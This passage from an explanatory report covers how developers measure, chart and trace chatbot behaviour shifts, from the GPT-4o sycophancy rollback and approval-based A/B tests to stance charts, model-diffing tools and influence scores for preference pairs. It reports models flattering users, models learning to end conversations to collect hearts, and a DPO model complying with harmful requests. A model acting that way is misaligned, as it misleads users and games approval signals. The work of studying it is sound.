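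Some of OpenAI's expert testers were less happy and said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' unease.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system message to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

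Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the version OpenAI restored was also too flattering. They point to a post by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, about "the last couple of" updates. An A/B test measures only the difference between two models, so it would not reveal sycophancy that both had to the same degree.

OpenAI then changed its process. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations and treat problems with personality and honesty as reasons to block a release. Testers' judgement could be enough to block one even when an A/B test looked good. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

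### Why approval can't reveal too much eagerness for approval

Users probably did like the new model, as OpenAI's test indicated. But approval can rise because a model is more useful or because it is more flattering, and total approval isn't enough to tell which.

Suppose users ask a chatbot about their business plans. They give a thumbs-up to 6% of answers that praise the plan and 4% of answers that criticise it. The old model praises half the plans, so its thumbs-up rate is 5.0%. If a new model praises 60% of the same plans, its rate is $0.6 \times 6\% + 0.4 \times 4\% = 5.2\%$. This is the same rise as in the sample-size example, and it comes entirely from telling more people what they want to hear. A model that praised the same plans as before but explained itself better might also score 5.2%. Adding more users to the test would give a more precise estimate of the rise, but it wouldn't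 show which kind of model caused it.

Training on approval makes this worse, because the test uses much the same signal that the model has learned to raise. People often send a heart to Meta's chatbot when ending a conversation, and Han and colleagues found that their models had learned to end conversations. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

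A longer test may not solve the problem either. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery, but some may keep coming back because of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. The finding is still a good reason not to treat frequent use as evidence that a model is good for its users.

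To detect sycophancy, the developer needs questions for which the answer that would please the user differs from a good answer. In one common test, the developer asks a factual question along with a wrong suggestion, such as that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen, and measures how often the model agrees.

### Later cases

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025 with results for both approval and sycophancy. During a two-week trial on live traffic, users who compared answers without knowing which model had written them preferred preliminary versions of Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company's announcement. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results on the factual test. Grok 4 had a sycophancy rate of 7%, compared with 19% for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't.

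The new model was more popular and more willing to agree with wrong suggestions, even though xAI says it trained the model to be less sycophantic. This doesn't prove that users preferred it because it agreed with them. The announcement doesn't name the previous model, and agreeing about chemistry may have little to do with how people judge everyday answers. But the 64.78% preference rate alone would have given no reason to suspect a problem.

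Approval can also fall when a model improves. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a study involving Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, yet some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. By October, an internal message warned that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

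Some people remained attached to the older model, GPT-4o, and protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire it in February 2026, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day (Fortune, 2026). Their complaints are good evidence of what they had lost, but not of whether GPT-4o had been better for them.

### Whose approval the average measures

The results of an A/B test reflect the people who use the product, and measures such as thumbs-up mostly reflect the few users who give ratings. Collective tuning usually aims to represent a wider public.

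Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, measured how much the choice of participants matters. For their project, HUMAINE, they paid 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each to two unnamed models at once. The participant then picked the better model overall and on each of four narrower qualities.

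The researchers ranked the models within each demographic group and compared those ranks with the models' overall ranks. The average difference was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preference could move one of them several places. The effect of politics may have been small partly because the most common topics were health, sport and technology. Petrova and colleagues work at Prolific, which recruits research participants and so benefits if developers decide they need representative samples. The finding about age is still worth taking seriously, because a chatbot's users can easily be younger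 than the public.

The following invented figures show how this could reverse a result:

| Age | Share of users | Share of the public | Change in thumbs-up rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60% | 30% | +0.5 |
| 35–54 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 55 and over | 10% | 40% | −0.5 |

The average change among users is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ points. Weighted by the age make-up of the public, it is $0.3 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.05$. The developer should report the results for all three age groups alongside either average, since −0.05 looks like indifference even though young users like the new model and old users dislike it. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the 10% of users who are over 55 account for 40% of the weight.

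If groups disagree, the developer may not have to pick a single model. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided the votes on LMArena by the language of the prompt. The best model on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell considerably short for some languages. They instead searched for a random mixture of models that does as well as possible for the worst-served group, and arrived at a mixture of four.

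With two models, the gain from serving a mix can be small. Suppose young users prefer the new model to the old one 60% of the time and older users 45%. If everyone gets the new model, its lowest win rate is 45%, against the old model among older users. Serving the new model two-thirds of the time and the old one otherwise raises the lowest win rate, for either group against either model, to 46.7%. Letting people choose their own model would probably serve both groups better.

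### Liking the model and getting what the public asked for

If a panel asks for balanced political answers and the retrained model gives them, its thumbs-up rate can still fall, say from 5.0% to 4.8%, because some users preferred hearing that they were right. The rate can also rise when the retrained model is no more balanced than before but has a friendlier tone.

One test can answer both questions if it has a measure for each. The main measure could be the share of political answers that set out both sides fairly, with the thumbs-up rate as a guardrail. Detecting a difference between 40% and 55% in the share of balanced answers takes about 170 political answers per arm. If 1% of users open with a political question, that takes about 17,000 users per arm, less than a tenth of the number needed to detect the 0.2-point rise in thumbs-up.

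The developer should compare only the answers to each user's first message, because what people write later depends on the model they got. For instance, if one-sided answers provoke arguments, the less balanced model will get more heated political questions, and the two models will no longer be answering the same kinds of prompt.

Users' ratings are unlikely to be a good substitute for measuring political balance directly. When HUMAINE's participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of their verdicts were ties, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely reveal such qualities, and a chat about cooking may not reveal political balance either.

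Even a careful judge may understand "balance" differently from the panel. The developer could show panel members pairs of unlabelled answers and ask which does more of what they had requested. This differs from asking which answer they prefer, and from the overall comparisons that raters made in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Some members may well prefer one answer but say the other does more of what they requested.

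## Showing a behavioural shift in charts and words

Once the developer has measured a shift, engineers will want to know which part of training to change next, and the people who gave input will want to know whether the model now does what they asked. Both groups should be able to check the result for themselves, and the chart they see can affect what they conclude.

### One shift in three displays

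Suppose a panel asked for more balanced answers about a proposed wealth tax. The developer puts 500 questions about the tax to two versions of the model, one trained with the panel's input and one without. A judge model labels each answer as support, neutral or oppose. The stance distribution is 40% support, 50% neutral and 10% oppose without the input, and 46% support, 38% neutral and 16% oppose with it.

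The simplest display is a bar chart of support alone. Support rises from 40% to 46%, so most readers would conclude that the panel's input made the model lean further towards the tax.

Two stacked bars, one for each arm's full distribution, lead to a different conclusion. Support and opposition both grew by six points, so support leads by 30 points in both arms, while neutral answers fell by 12. Among the answers that take a side, the share in favour of the tax fell from 40 out of 50 (80%) to 46 out of 62 (74%). The main change is therefore that the model takes sides more often, which is the opposite of what the panel wanted.

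A difference plot adds the uncertainty. It has one row for each quantity, with a dot for the change, a bar for the 95% interval and a vertical line at zero. The paired calculation needs to know how the answers to individual questions changed, so suppose they moved like this:

| Answer without the input | Support with it | Neutral with it | Oppose with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 170 | 25 | 5 |
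| Neutral | 55 | 155 | 40 |
| Oppose | 5 | 10 | 35 |

The plot would then contain these values:

| Quantity | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support | +6 | 2.3 to 9.7 |
| Neutral | −12 | −16.3 to −7.7 |
| Opposition | +6 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Support minus opposition | 0 | −5.1 to 5.1 |

Support leads opposition by the same margin in both arms, but the last row shows that the data are also consistent with a five-point change in that margin in either direction. The stacked bars alone could give the impression that the margin did not change.

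When Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model with DPO on UltraFeedback, its average support on abortion questions rose by 7 points, opposition rose by 6 and neutrality fell by 13. On climate change, opposition rose by 10 points and neutrality fell by 10 while support barely changed, so a chart of support alone would have shown almost none of the shift.

"Neutral" covers both refusals and balanced answers, so it helps to show the two separately within each bar. If the 12 points came entirely from refusals, the panel might be less worried.

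### What the difference looks like

The easiest way to show readers what a balanced or one-sided answer sounds like, which percentages can't do, is to put the two arms' answers to the same prompt side by side. In tests of *Lexara* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models that use charts to answer questions about data, participants found the side-by-side view the most intuitive place to start, and one found the detailed breakdown of scores "almost too much at first".

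Huang and colleagues used side-by-side answers, which readers can understand without training in statistics, to show how their two constitutions had affected tone. One prompt complained about a shopper with too many items in the express checkout line. The public model suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt, while the Standard model declined to judge the shopper's behaviour. When asked whether to legalise murder, the public model tended to argue against it, while the Standard model tended to refuse to discuss it.

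Selectively chosen examples can misrepresent a behavioural shift. In the earlier comparison of arms A and B on 500 political prompts, arm B took sides six percentage points more often, but on 40 prompts only arm A took a side. A presenter who showed only those 40 could persuade an audience that arm A was the more one-sided model.

It is safer to draw examples at random, include prompts on which the arms behaved alike, and print the overall counts beside the examples. Panel members could also type in their own prompts. A single answer to a prompt can still be unrepresentative. *Beyond One Output* (2026) presents a tool that combines many outputs into a graph and colours them by prompt. The tool was built to compare prompts, but the same kind of graph could compare two arms.

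Reading pairs one at a time becomes impractical with thousands of prompts. Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Comparator*, describe a tool built at Google that links individual answers to summary charts. Its main table has a row for each prompt, with both answers, a judge model's score and a summary of the judge's reasons. The charts beside it cover three questions:

- When does one model do better? The tool calculates win rates for each category of prompt, such as coding or email writing.
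- Why did the judge prefer it? A language model turns the judge's reasons into short bullet points and proposes labels for common themes, such as "is more concise". The tool then matches the bullet points to the labels by similarity of meaning and counts them for each model.
- How do the answers differ? The tool lists phrases of up to seven words that are much more common in one model's answers. Users can also write their own tests, for example for bulleted lists.

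Clicking a chart filters the table, so an engineer can go straight from a surprising number to the answers that produced it. In its first three months, more than 400 people used the tool on over 1,000 comparisons.

The counts of reasons are easy to misread because the tool summarises only the reasons that favour the winning answer. A model that wins more often will therefore have a higher count for almost every reason. Suppose model A wins 70 comparisons and model B wins 30, and the judge mentions conciseness in a fifth of the wins on each side. The chart would show 14 mentions for A and 6 for B, even though the judge was equally likely to praise either model's wins for conciseness. Dividing each count by the model's number of wins removes this effect.

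Kahng and colleagues watched six coworkers use the tool. One participant hid the judge's scores and tried to predict them from the answers. This would also be a good exercise for panel members. If they often disagreed with the judge about which answers were balanced, the developer would have reason to distrust the summary charts.

### How large, when, and for whom

To show the size of a shift, the developer should plot the difference between arms and state whether its interval includes variation between training runs. Charts often show each arm's result with its own error bar instead, and readers tend to assume that overlapping bars mean there is no real difference. For arms A and B, the separate 95% intervals overlap (53.7–62.3% and 59.8–68.2%), but the paired interval for the difference excludes zero.

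Stance curves show when a shift happened by plotting the stance distribution at checkpoints saved during training. Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps when training on WildChat and every 100 steps when training on Alpaca. A line between two checkpoints makes a change look gradual even if it happened within a few steps, so it helps to mark each tested checkpoint on the curve.

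Heatmaps break a shift down by group, topic or value, with a coloured cell for each combination. Huang and colleagues used one for their OpinionQA results. The gap of two to three points between their models can look large on a colour scale that runs from the lowest cell to the highest, but would be almost invisible on a scale from 0 to 100. The colours also don't show error, and in a heatmap with 100 cells, about five will pass the usual 5% test by chance. Printing the difference and its interval in each cell takes more space but shows both the size of the shift and its uncertainty.

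A heatmap can show a pattern that an average hides. Suppose half of the 500 wealth-tax questions invite an argument for the tax, such as "How would a wealth tax help?", and half invite one against it. On the first half, support rises by 12 points and neutrality falls by 12. On the second half, opposition rises by 12 and neutrality falls by 12. The averages across all the questions are the same as before, at +6 for support, −12 for neutrality and +6 for opposition. But the model now more often takes the side that the question invites, and this needs a different fix from a general loss of balance. A heatmap with a row for each type of question would make the pattern clear.

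### Maps of opinions and answers

Two-dimensional maps place similar people or similar answers close together so readers can look for clusters. One way to draw such a map is principal component analysis, which keeps only the two directions in which the data vary most.

A flat map discards some of the differences between answers, which can distort the distances it shows. For example, four answers that all differ equally from one another can't be drawn equally far apart on a page. If the map places them at the corners of a square, those at opposite corners will look 41% further apart than neighbouring ones. The distortion can be much worse with hundreds of dimensions, so the developer should check any apparent cluster against the original distances.

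Maps of people also leave out what they agree on. Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average, so a statement that everyone supports has no effect on the map. Huang and colleagues' map divided participants into two opinion groups, which could suggest a polarised public. They also calculated a polarisation index for each statement:

$$PI = 1 - \left|\frac{n_{\text{agree}} - n_{\text{disagree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\right|$$

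The index is 0 if everyone votes the same way and 1 if the votes are evenly split. Its median was 0.25, which corresponds to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes, so participants largely agreed on most statements. Huang and colleagues also provide bars showing each group's votes on a statement, which make this agreement easier to see than the map does.

Maps of answers can also hide differences in stance, because topic usually affects a text's position more than stance does. Two arms' answers about abortion will be close together and far from their answers about taxes, so the arms may seem to overlap completely even if their stances differ. Subtracting one arm's embedding from the other's for each prompt, as Movva and colleagues did with preference pairs, removes much of the effect of topic.

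### Describing the difference in words

All of these charts require someone to choose what to measure. A language model can instead read both arms' answers and propose the differences. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does this and then tests the proposals. Each difference, called a "vibe", is a scale with two ends, such as formal to friendly.

First, GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and suggests scales on which the models differ. A summary keeps the most frequent suggestions. Two smaller judge models then compare the models' answers on each scale. They see each pair in both orders, with the usual tie if a judge's verdicts differ. The combined verdict $v$ is 1 if model A's answer is further along the scale, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if they are level or the scale doesn't apply. The separability score is the average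 verdict over $N$ prompts:

$$\text{sep} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x v(x) = \frac{n_A - n_B}{N}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of prompts on which each model's answer is further along. The method drops a scale if its separability is below 0.05. It also drops a scale if the judges' agreement is below 0.2 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o then looks at the pairs that the surviving scales can't tell apart and suggests new ones, usually for three rounds in total.

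The final tests use held-out prompts. One classifier uses the verdicts to predict which model wrote which answer, and another uses them to predict which answer people preferred. Random guessing would score about 50% on either test.

Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. Using ten scales discovered by reading the models' answers, they could identify the model 80% of the time and predict people's preferences 61% of the time. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics, all of which voters tended to like. With ten common scales that GPT-4o had listed in advance, they could identify the model only 72% of the time but predict preferences equally well. The discovered scales were therefore better for telling the models apart, but no better for explaining why people preferred one of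 them.

VibeCheck also compares its method's findings with those of 200 people who, in an earlier project, described how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. The method found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts, so a panel concerned about honesty should not rely on it alone.

Accuracy at identifying a model can be high even when the differences don't matter. On mathematics problems that both GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B solved, the accuracy was 97%, and one of the clearest differences was that Llama put headings such as "Step 1" above its working. The developer should first run the method on a null comparison and use its accuracy there, rather than 50%, as the baseline.

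### Fixed lists of traits

Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that running VibeCheck again can produce different scales. This makes several arms hard to compare, because each comparison may use different terms. The toolkit that Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) present in *Feedback Forensics* can discover traits, but it also has a fixed list of 40, such as "is more polite" and "refuses to answer the question". They ran VibeCheck and Inverse Constitutional AI on the choices of expert and non-expert raters, and neither method gave any trait exactly the same name for both groups. A fixed list keeps the names the same but misses any change that isn't on it. Using discovery to extend the list, then testing the extended list on fresh prompts, combines consistent names with the ability to find new traits.

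Feedback Forensics measures a trait's strength by multiplying the share of pairs to which the trait applies by a version of Cohen's kappa that treats 50% agreement as chance. If the trait applies to 60% of pairs, and arm A's answer has more of it in 75% of those, kappa is $(0.75-0.5)/0.5 = 0.5$ and the strength is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. This equals VibeCheck's separability score, which is the share of all pairs in which arm A has more of the trait minus the share in which arm B does, or $0.45 - 0.15 = 0.3$.

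Both scores measure how consistently two models differ, not how much they differ. If every answer from arm A is ten words longer than arm B's, a judge that detects the difference will give verbosity a strength close to 1. Calling arm A "much more verbose" would be misleading, so the score should appear beside an ordinary measurement, such as the average word count.

Findeis and colleagues used the toolkit to compare the public version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, with an experimental version that Chatbot Arena tested at the time. Relative to the public version, the experimental one scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.95 for enthusiasm and −0.75 for conciseness. The experimental version was no longer accessible, but Chatbot Arena had published its answers, so the researchers gave the public version the same prompts. Outsiders could check a panel's effect in the same way if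 the developer published both arms' answers to a set of prompts.

But the choice of judge can change the description. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.47 for politeness relative to GPT-4o when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, but −0.22 when Claude Haiku 4.5 was. When a result was statistically significant under both judges, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. The size of a difference between two model families varied more, typically changing by about 0.1 between judges and in one case by 0.54. Findeis and colleagues removed the results for casual language from one of their charts because the judges disagreed so much about it. A claim such as "the new model is more polite" therefore needs checking with the second judge recommended earlier.

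Human judgements are a useful further check, especially on harder traits. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs of answers for ten traits. When they and Gemini 2.5 Flash both marked a trait as applicable, their labels agreed on which answer had more of it 88% of the time on average, but only 64% for factual correctness.

Newer methods simplify the search for differences or look below the level of whole answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests a short procedure on 1,000 real user prompts. A language model notes the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt, the procedure groups similar notes, and a model summarises each group as one hypothesis. The direction of each hypothesis is based on the majority of notes in its group, so a 51 to 49 split could become a statement that one model is more cautious. Printing the split next to the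 hypothesis would show readers how close it was.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for contexts in which one model is more likely than another to generate particular words or punctuation, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements. An engineer might use this to track down a change in tone, but a panel member would probably learn more from reading a few answers.

### Reporting back to participants

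A panel member may also want to know what happened to their own contribution. With written principles, much of this is traceable. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised statements and votes, along with the code they used to build the constitution. They also describe how they handled the statements:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewording | "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users" |
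| Removal | "The AI should report illegal activity" was dropped because a constitution can't give a model that ability |
| Merging | Two statements about thoughtful, truthful and honest help became one |
| Conversion into an instruction | "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful" |

A developer could send each participant a short record of this kind for their own statements, including why any were removed. The record should also cover the model's behaviour. For each principle, it could give the share of answers in each arm that followed the principle, the interval for the difference, and a few randomly chosen pairs of answers.

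The effects of rankings are harder to trace. If 1,000 people supply 2,000 preference pairs, each person contributes 0.1% of the data, and a chart comparing two arms can't isolate one person's effect. The developer can report the panel's overall effect, but shouldn't tell a member that their vote produced a particular answer. Influence scores can estimate the effect of individual pairs, but with considerable uncertainty.

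It is also worth testing whether participants understand what they receive. The six people in Kahng and colleagues' study were Google staff who regularly evaluate models. *Beyond One Output* used crowdsourced participants, but asked them to act as someone improving a prompt. Neither study had panel members read about a model shaped by their own input.

The developer in the wealth-tax example could test the two charts by randomly giving each panel member either the chart of support alone or the stacked bars, then asking whether the model had become more one-sided, more favourable to the tax, or both. If 50% answered correctly with one chart and 70% with the other, about 90 people per chart would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

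A second experiment could test whether people see their own influence where there is none. Some panel members would compare models trained with and without the panel's input, and others would compare two models trained on identical data with different seeds. Everyone would say how much the differences reflected what they had requested. If both groups reported about the same amount of influence, the developer could not treat those reports as evidence that the panel's input had changed the model.

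## Tracing a shift to particular preference pairs

Suppose panel A's model is less balanced than the starting model, even though the panel usually chose the balanced answer. The developer will want to know which of the panel's choices caused the shift. The most direct way to find out is to retrain without some of the preference pairs and see whether the shift disappears.

### Leaving pairs out and retraining

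For a single pair $d$ in a dataset $D$, the leave-one-out effect is

$$\text{LOO}(d) = f(\theta_D) - f(\theta_{D\setminus d})$$

Here $\theta_D$ stands for the parameters after training on the whole dataset, $\theta_{D\setminus d}$ for the parameters after training without the pair $d$, and $f$ for a measure of behaviour, such as the share of balanced answers. With that measure, a positive effect means including the pair made the model more balanced.

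Testing each pair in a set of 2,000 individually would take 2,001 training runs, and the results would be almost useless. If all the pairs together raise the share of balanced answers by six percentage points, the average pair contributes 0.003 points. In the earlier example with three seeds, the difference between two arms had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. To measure one pair's effect with a standard error of 0.001 points, the developer would need nearly seven million pairs of runs.

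Leaving out a large group is more realistic. If the panel's older members account for three of the six points, about ten pairs of runs should be enough to detect their effect. But leaving out a group also makes the dataset smaller, so the comparison model should be trained with the same number of preference pairs removed at random.

### Estimating the effect from one model

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Instead of deleting a pair, imagine giving it a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss. If $\ell(d_i,\theta)$ is the loss on pair $i$ and there are $N$ pairs, the parameters become

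$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(d_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(d,\theta)\right]$$

At a minimum, the gradient of the expression in brackets is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell(d) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(d)$$

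where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. A pair shifts the parameters less in directions where the loss rises steeply.

Each pair already has a weight of $1/N$, so deleting it amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$. Multiplying the resulting shift in the parameters by the gradient of $f$ gives the estimate:

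$$\text{LOO}(d) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(d)$$

This requires an $f$ that changes smoothly with the parameters. A count of balanced answers doesn't change smoothly, so the developer can instead use the log-probability of a balanced answer minus that of a one-sided answer.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) compares such estimates with actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits and finds that they match closely. Language models are a harder case because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and the loss can have many separate minima. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes the classical method as fragile in deep models because of these multiple minima.

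The Hessian is also too large to compute. For a model with a billion parameters, it has $10^{18}$ entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, or replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product of two gradients.

### The score for a DPO pair

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, worked out this dot product for DPO. Without the constant $1/N$, which doesn't affect the ranking, the influence score of a pair is

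$$s(d) = \beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\; t^\top (g_w - g_l)$$

It has three parts:

- The gradient difference $g_w - g_l$ is the direction in which the pair pushes the parameters. Each $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of one response. As before, whatever the two responses share largely cancels.
- The target direction $t$ is the direction that increases the behaviour of interest. Zhang and colleagues calculate it from a separate validation set of preference pairs, by averaging their weighted gradient differences. For balance, the developer could write pairs in which the chosen answer is balanced and the rejected one isn't. The dot product is positive if the training pair pushes the same way as these examples.
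- The weight $\beta(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ depends on how well the model has already learned the pair. $\Delta$ is the difference inside the brackets of the DPO loss. It starts at 0, which makes the weight $\beta/2$, and the weight shrinks towards zero as $\Delta$ grows.

For example, if a model has two parameters and the target direction is $t = (1,-1)$, raising the first parameter makes answers more balanced and raising the second makes them less balanced. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has just begun, the weight is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$.

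| Pair | Gradient difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | $(2, 1)$ | $0.05 \times (2 - 1) = 0.05$ |
| Second | $(1, 3)$ | $0.05 \times (1 - 3) = -0.10$ |

The first pair pushed the model towards balance, and the second pushed it away twice as strongly. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the second pair would reverse its gradient difference, changing its score from −0.10 to 0.10. The swap would therefore raise the total by 0.20, whereas removing the pair would raise it by 0.10.

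A pair's score also depends on when in training it is calculated. By the time $\Delta$ has reached 2 for the first pair, the pair's weight has fallen to 0.012, and its score has fallen too. A pair that had a large effect early in training can therefore look unimportant at the end. TracIn, a method that *OptiSelect* reviews, addresses this by adding up gradient dot products from several checkpoints.

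TracIn also doesn't account for the fact that most language models are trained with optimisers that take larger steps in some parameters than in others. If the steps in the second parameter are only a quarter as large, the second pair's score becomes $0.05 \times (1 - 0.25 \times 3) = 0.0125$, which is positive. The same pair now appears to have pushed the model slightly towards balance, so a developer should use a method that accounts for the optimiser.

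The choice of target direction can also tie the score more closely to an observed shift. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used a model's answers from before and after a training stage as the two responses in each evaluation pair. A developer comparing two arms could likewise pair arm A's and arm B's answers to the same prompt.

### Tests on preference data

Some of the best evidence that these scores find real problems comes from reward models. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF after flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. They then scored every pair against a validation set whose chosen answers were short and helpful.

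A randomly picked flipped pair looked more suspicious than a randomly picked unflipped one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, with 4.17% of the labels flipped to favour sycophantic answers, the figure was 71%. Methods based on how unusual a pair looked, or on the reward model's uncertainty about it, scored about 60%.

They also ran the length test on the original data, without flipping any labels, and asked people to check the 100 most suspicious pairs. The checkers judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs, so the score is useful to anyone checking a panel's data by hand. However, the checkers judged 38 of the 100 suspicious pairs correctly labelled and the other 15 ties, so a developer shouldn't delete pairs based on the score alone.

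The validation set can be small, since about 50 pairs were enough to detect the biases, but it has to resemble the training data. With validation pairs from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. Min and colleagues took 11.1 hours to compute and compress the gradients for 100,000 pairs, but calculating the scores afterwards took only 92 seconds. A developer could therefore test many behaviours in little more time than it takes to test one.

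Removing the pairs with the worst scores may do little for a model's overall quality. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Removing the worst 10% and retraining raised its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, a gain they report was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error on an accuracy near 60% is about three points.

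They also ranked the pairs using a close approximation of the Hessian and again using the identity matrix in its place. The two rankings mostly agreed about the worst pairs, but agreed about the best ones barely more than chance. Removing the best 30% according to the identity-matrix ranking left the retrained reward model no more accurate than guessing, while removing the best 30% according to the Hessian ranking left it about 56% accurate. The identity matrix was therefore better for finding the pairs that had taught the model most, even though it is the cruder approximation, so it is worth trying more than one version of these scores.

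Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with middling scores can be better to train on than the highest-scoring ones. They trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, scored the pairs against 3,000 others, and split them into thirds by score. They then continued training on each third separately. The lowest third made the models worse at predicting the preferences in a test set. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, which suggests overfitting. Only the middle third gave a steady improvement.

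They therefore recommend keeping only pairs with middling scores, a rule they call the truncated influence function. They tested it on Pythia-410M, which is small enough that they could score every pair. When the model was trained on only the middling pairs, a judge model preferred its answers to the SFT model's 85% of the time, compared with 75% when it was trained on all the pairs.

This evidence concerns which pairs improve a model, whereas a developer tracing a shift needs to know which pairs caused it. The highest-scoring pairs may have caused the shift if they pushed the model too far in one direction.

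Scoring the 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested two quicker measures. One is $\Delta$ itself. The other is the current model's loss on a pair minus the loss of a model tuned on the validation set. Computing both took about five minutes. The quicker measures selected different pairs for different models, particularly for models from different families. A pair's score therefore depends partly on the model, and the developer should calculate it on the model whose behaviour they want to explain.

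### Ranking pairs by their activations

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) avoid training gradients. They studied OLMo 2, an open model whose training data and checkpoints were published by its developer, AllenAI. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It did so in 7.6% of answers to 120 such prompts, while the SFT model almost never did.

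Their method looks for training pairs that differ in the same way as the model's old and new answers:

1. Collect prompts that the SFT model refuses and the DPO model sometimes answers harmfully. Xiao and Aranguri used 150.
2. Run both answers to each prompt through the SFT model, average the activations over each answer, and subtract the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The mean of these differences is the probe.
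3. Do the same for every training pair, subtracting the rejected response's average from the chosen one's.
4. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe, a score from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two directions agree.

Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the vectors. A pair whose responses barely differ can therefore rank as high as one whose responses differ a great deal, even though the first pair probably changed the model less.

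Ranking all 378,341 pairs cost about \$30, compared with \$320 for LESS, a gradient-based method that accounts for the optimiser. Having a judge model rate the toxicity of each response and ranking the pairs by the difference cost \$500. To see which ranking was best, Xiao and Aranguri removed the top pairs from each and retrained from the SFT model. In other runs, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs instead. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining.

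| Change to the data | Random pairs | Gradients | Activations | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
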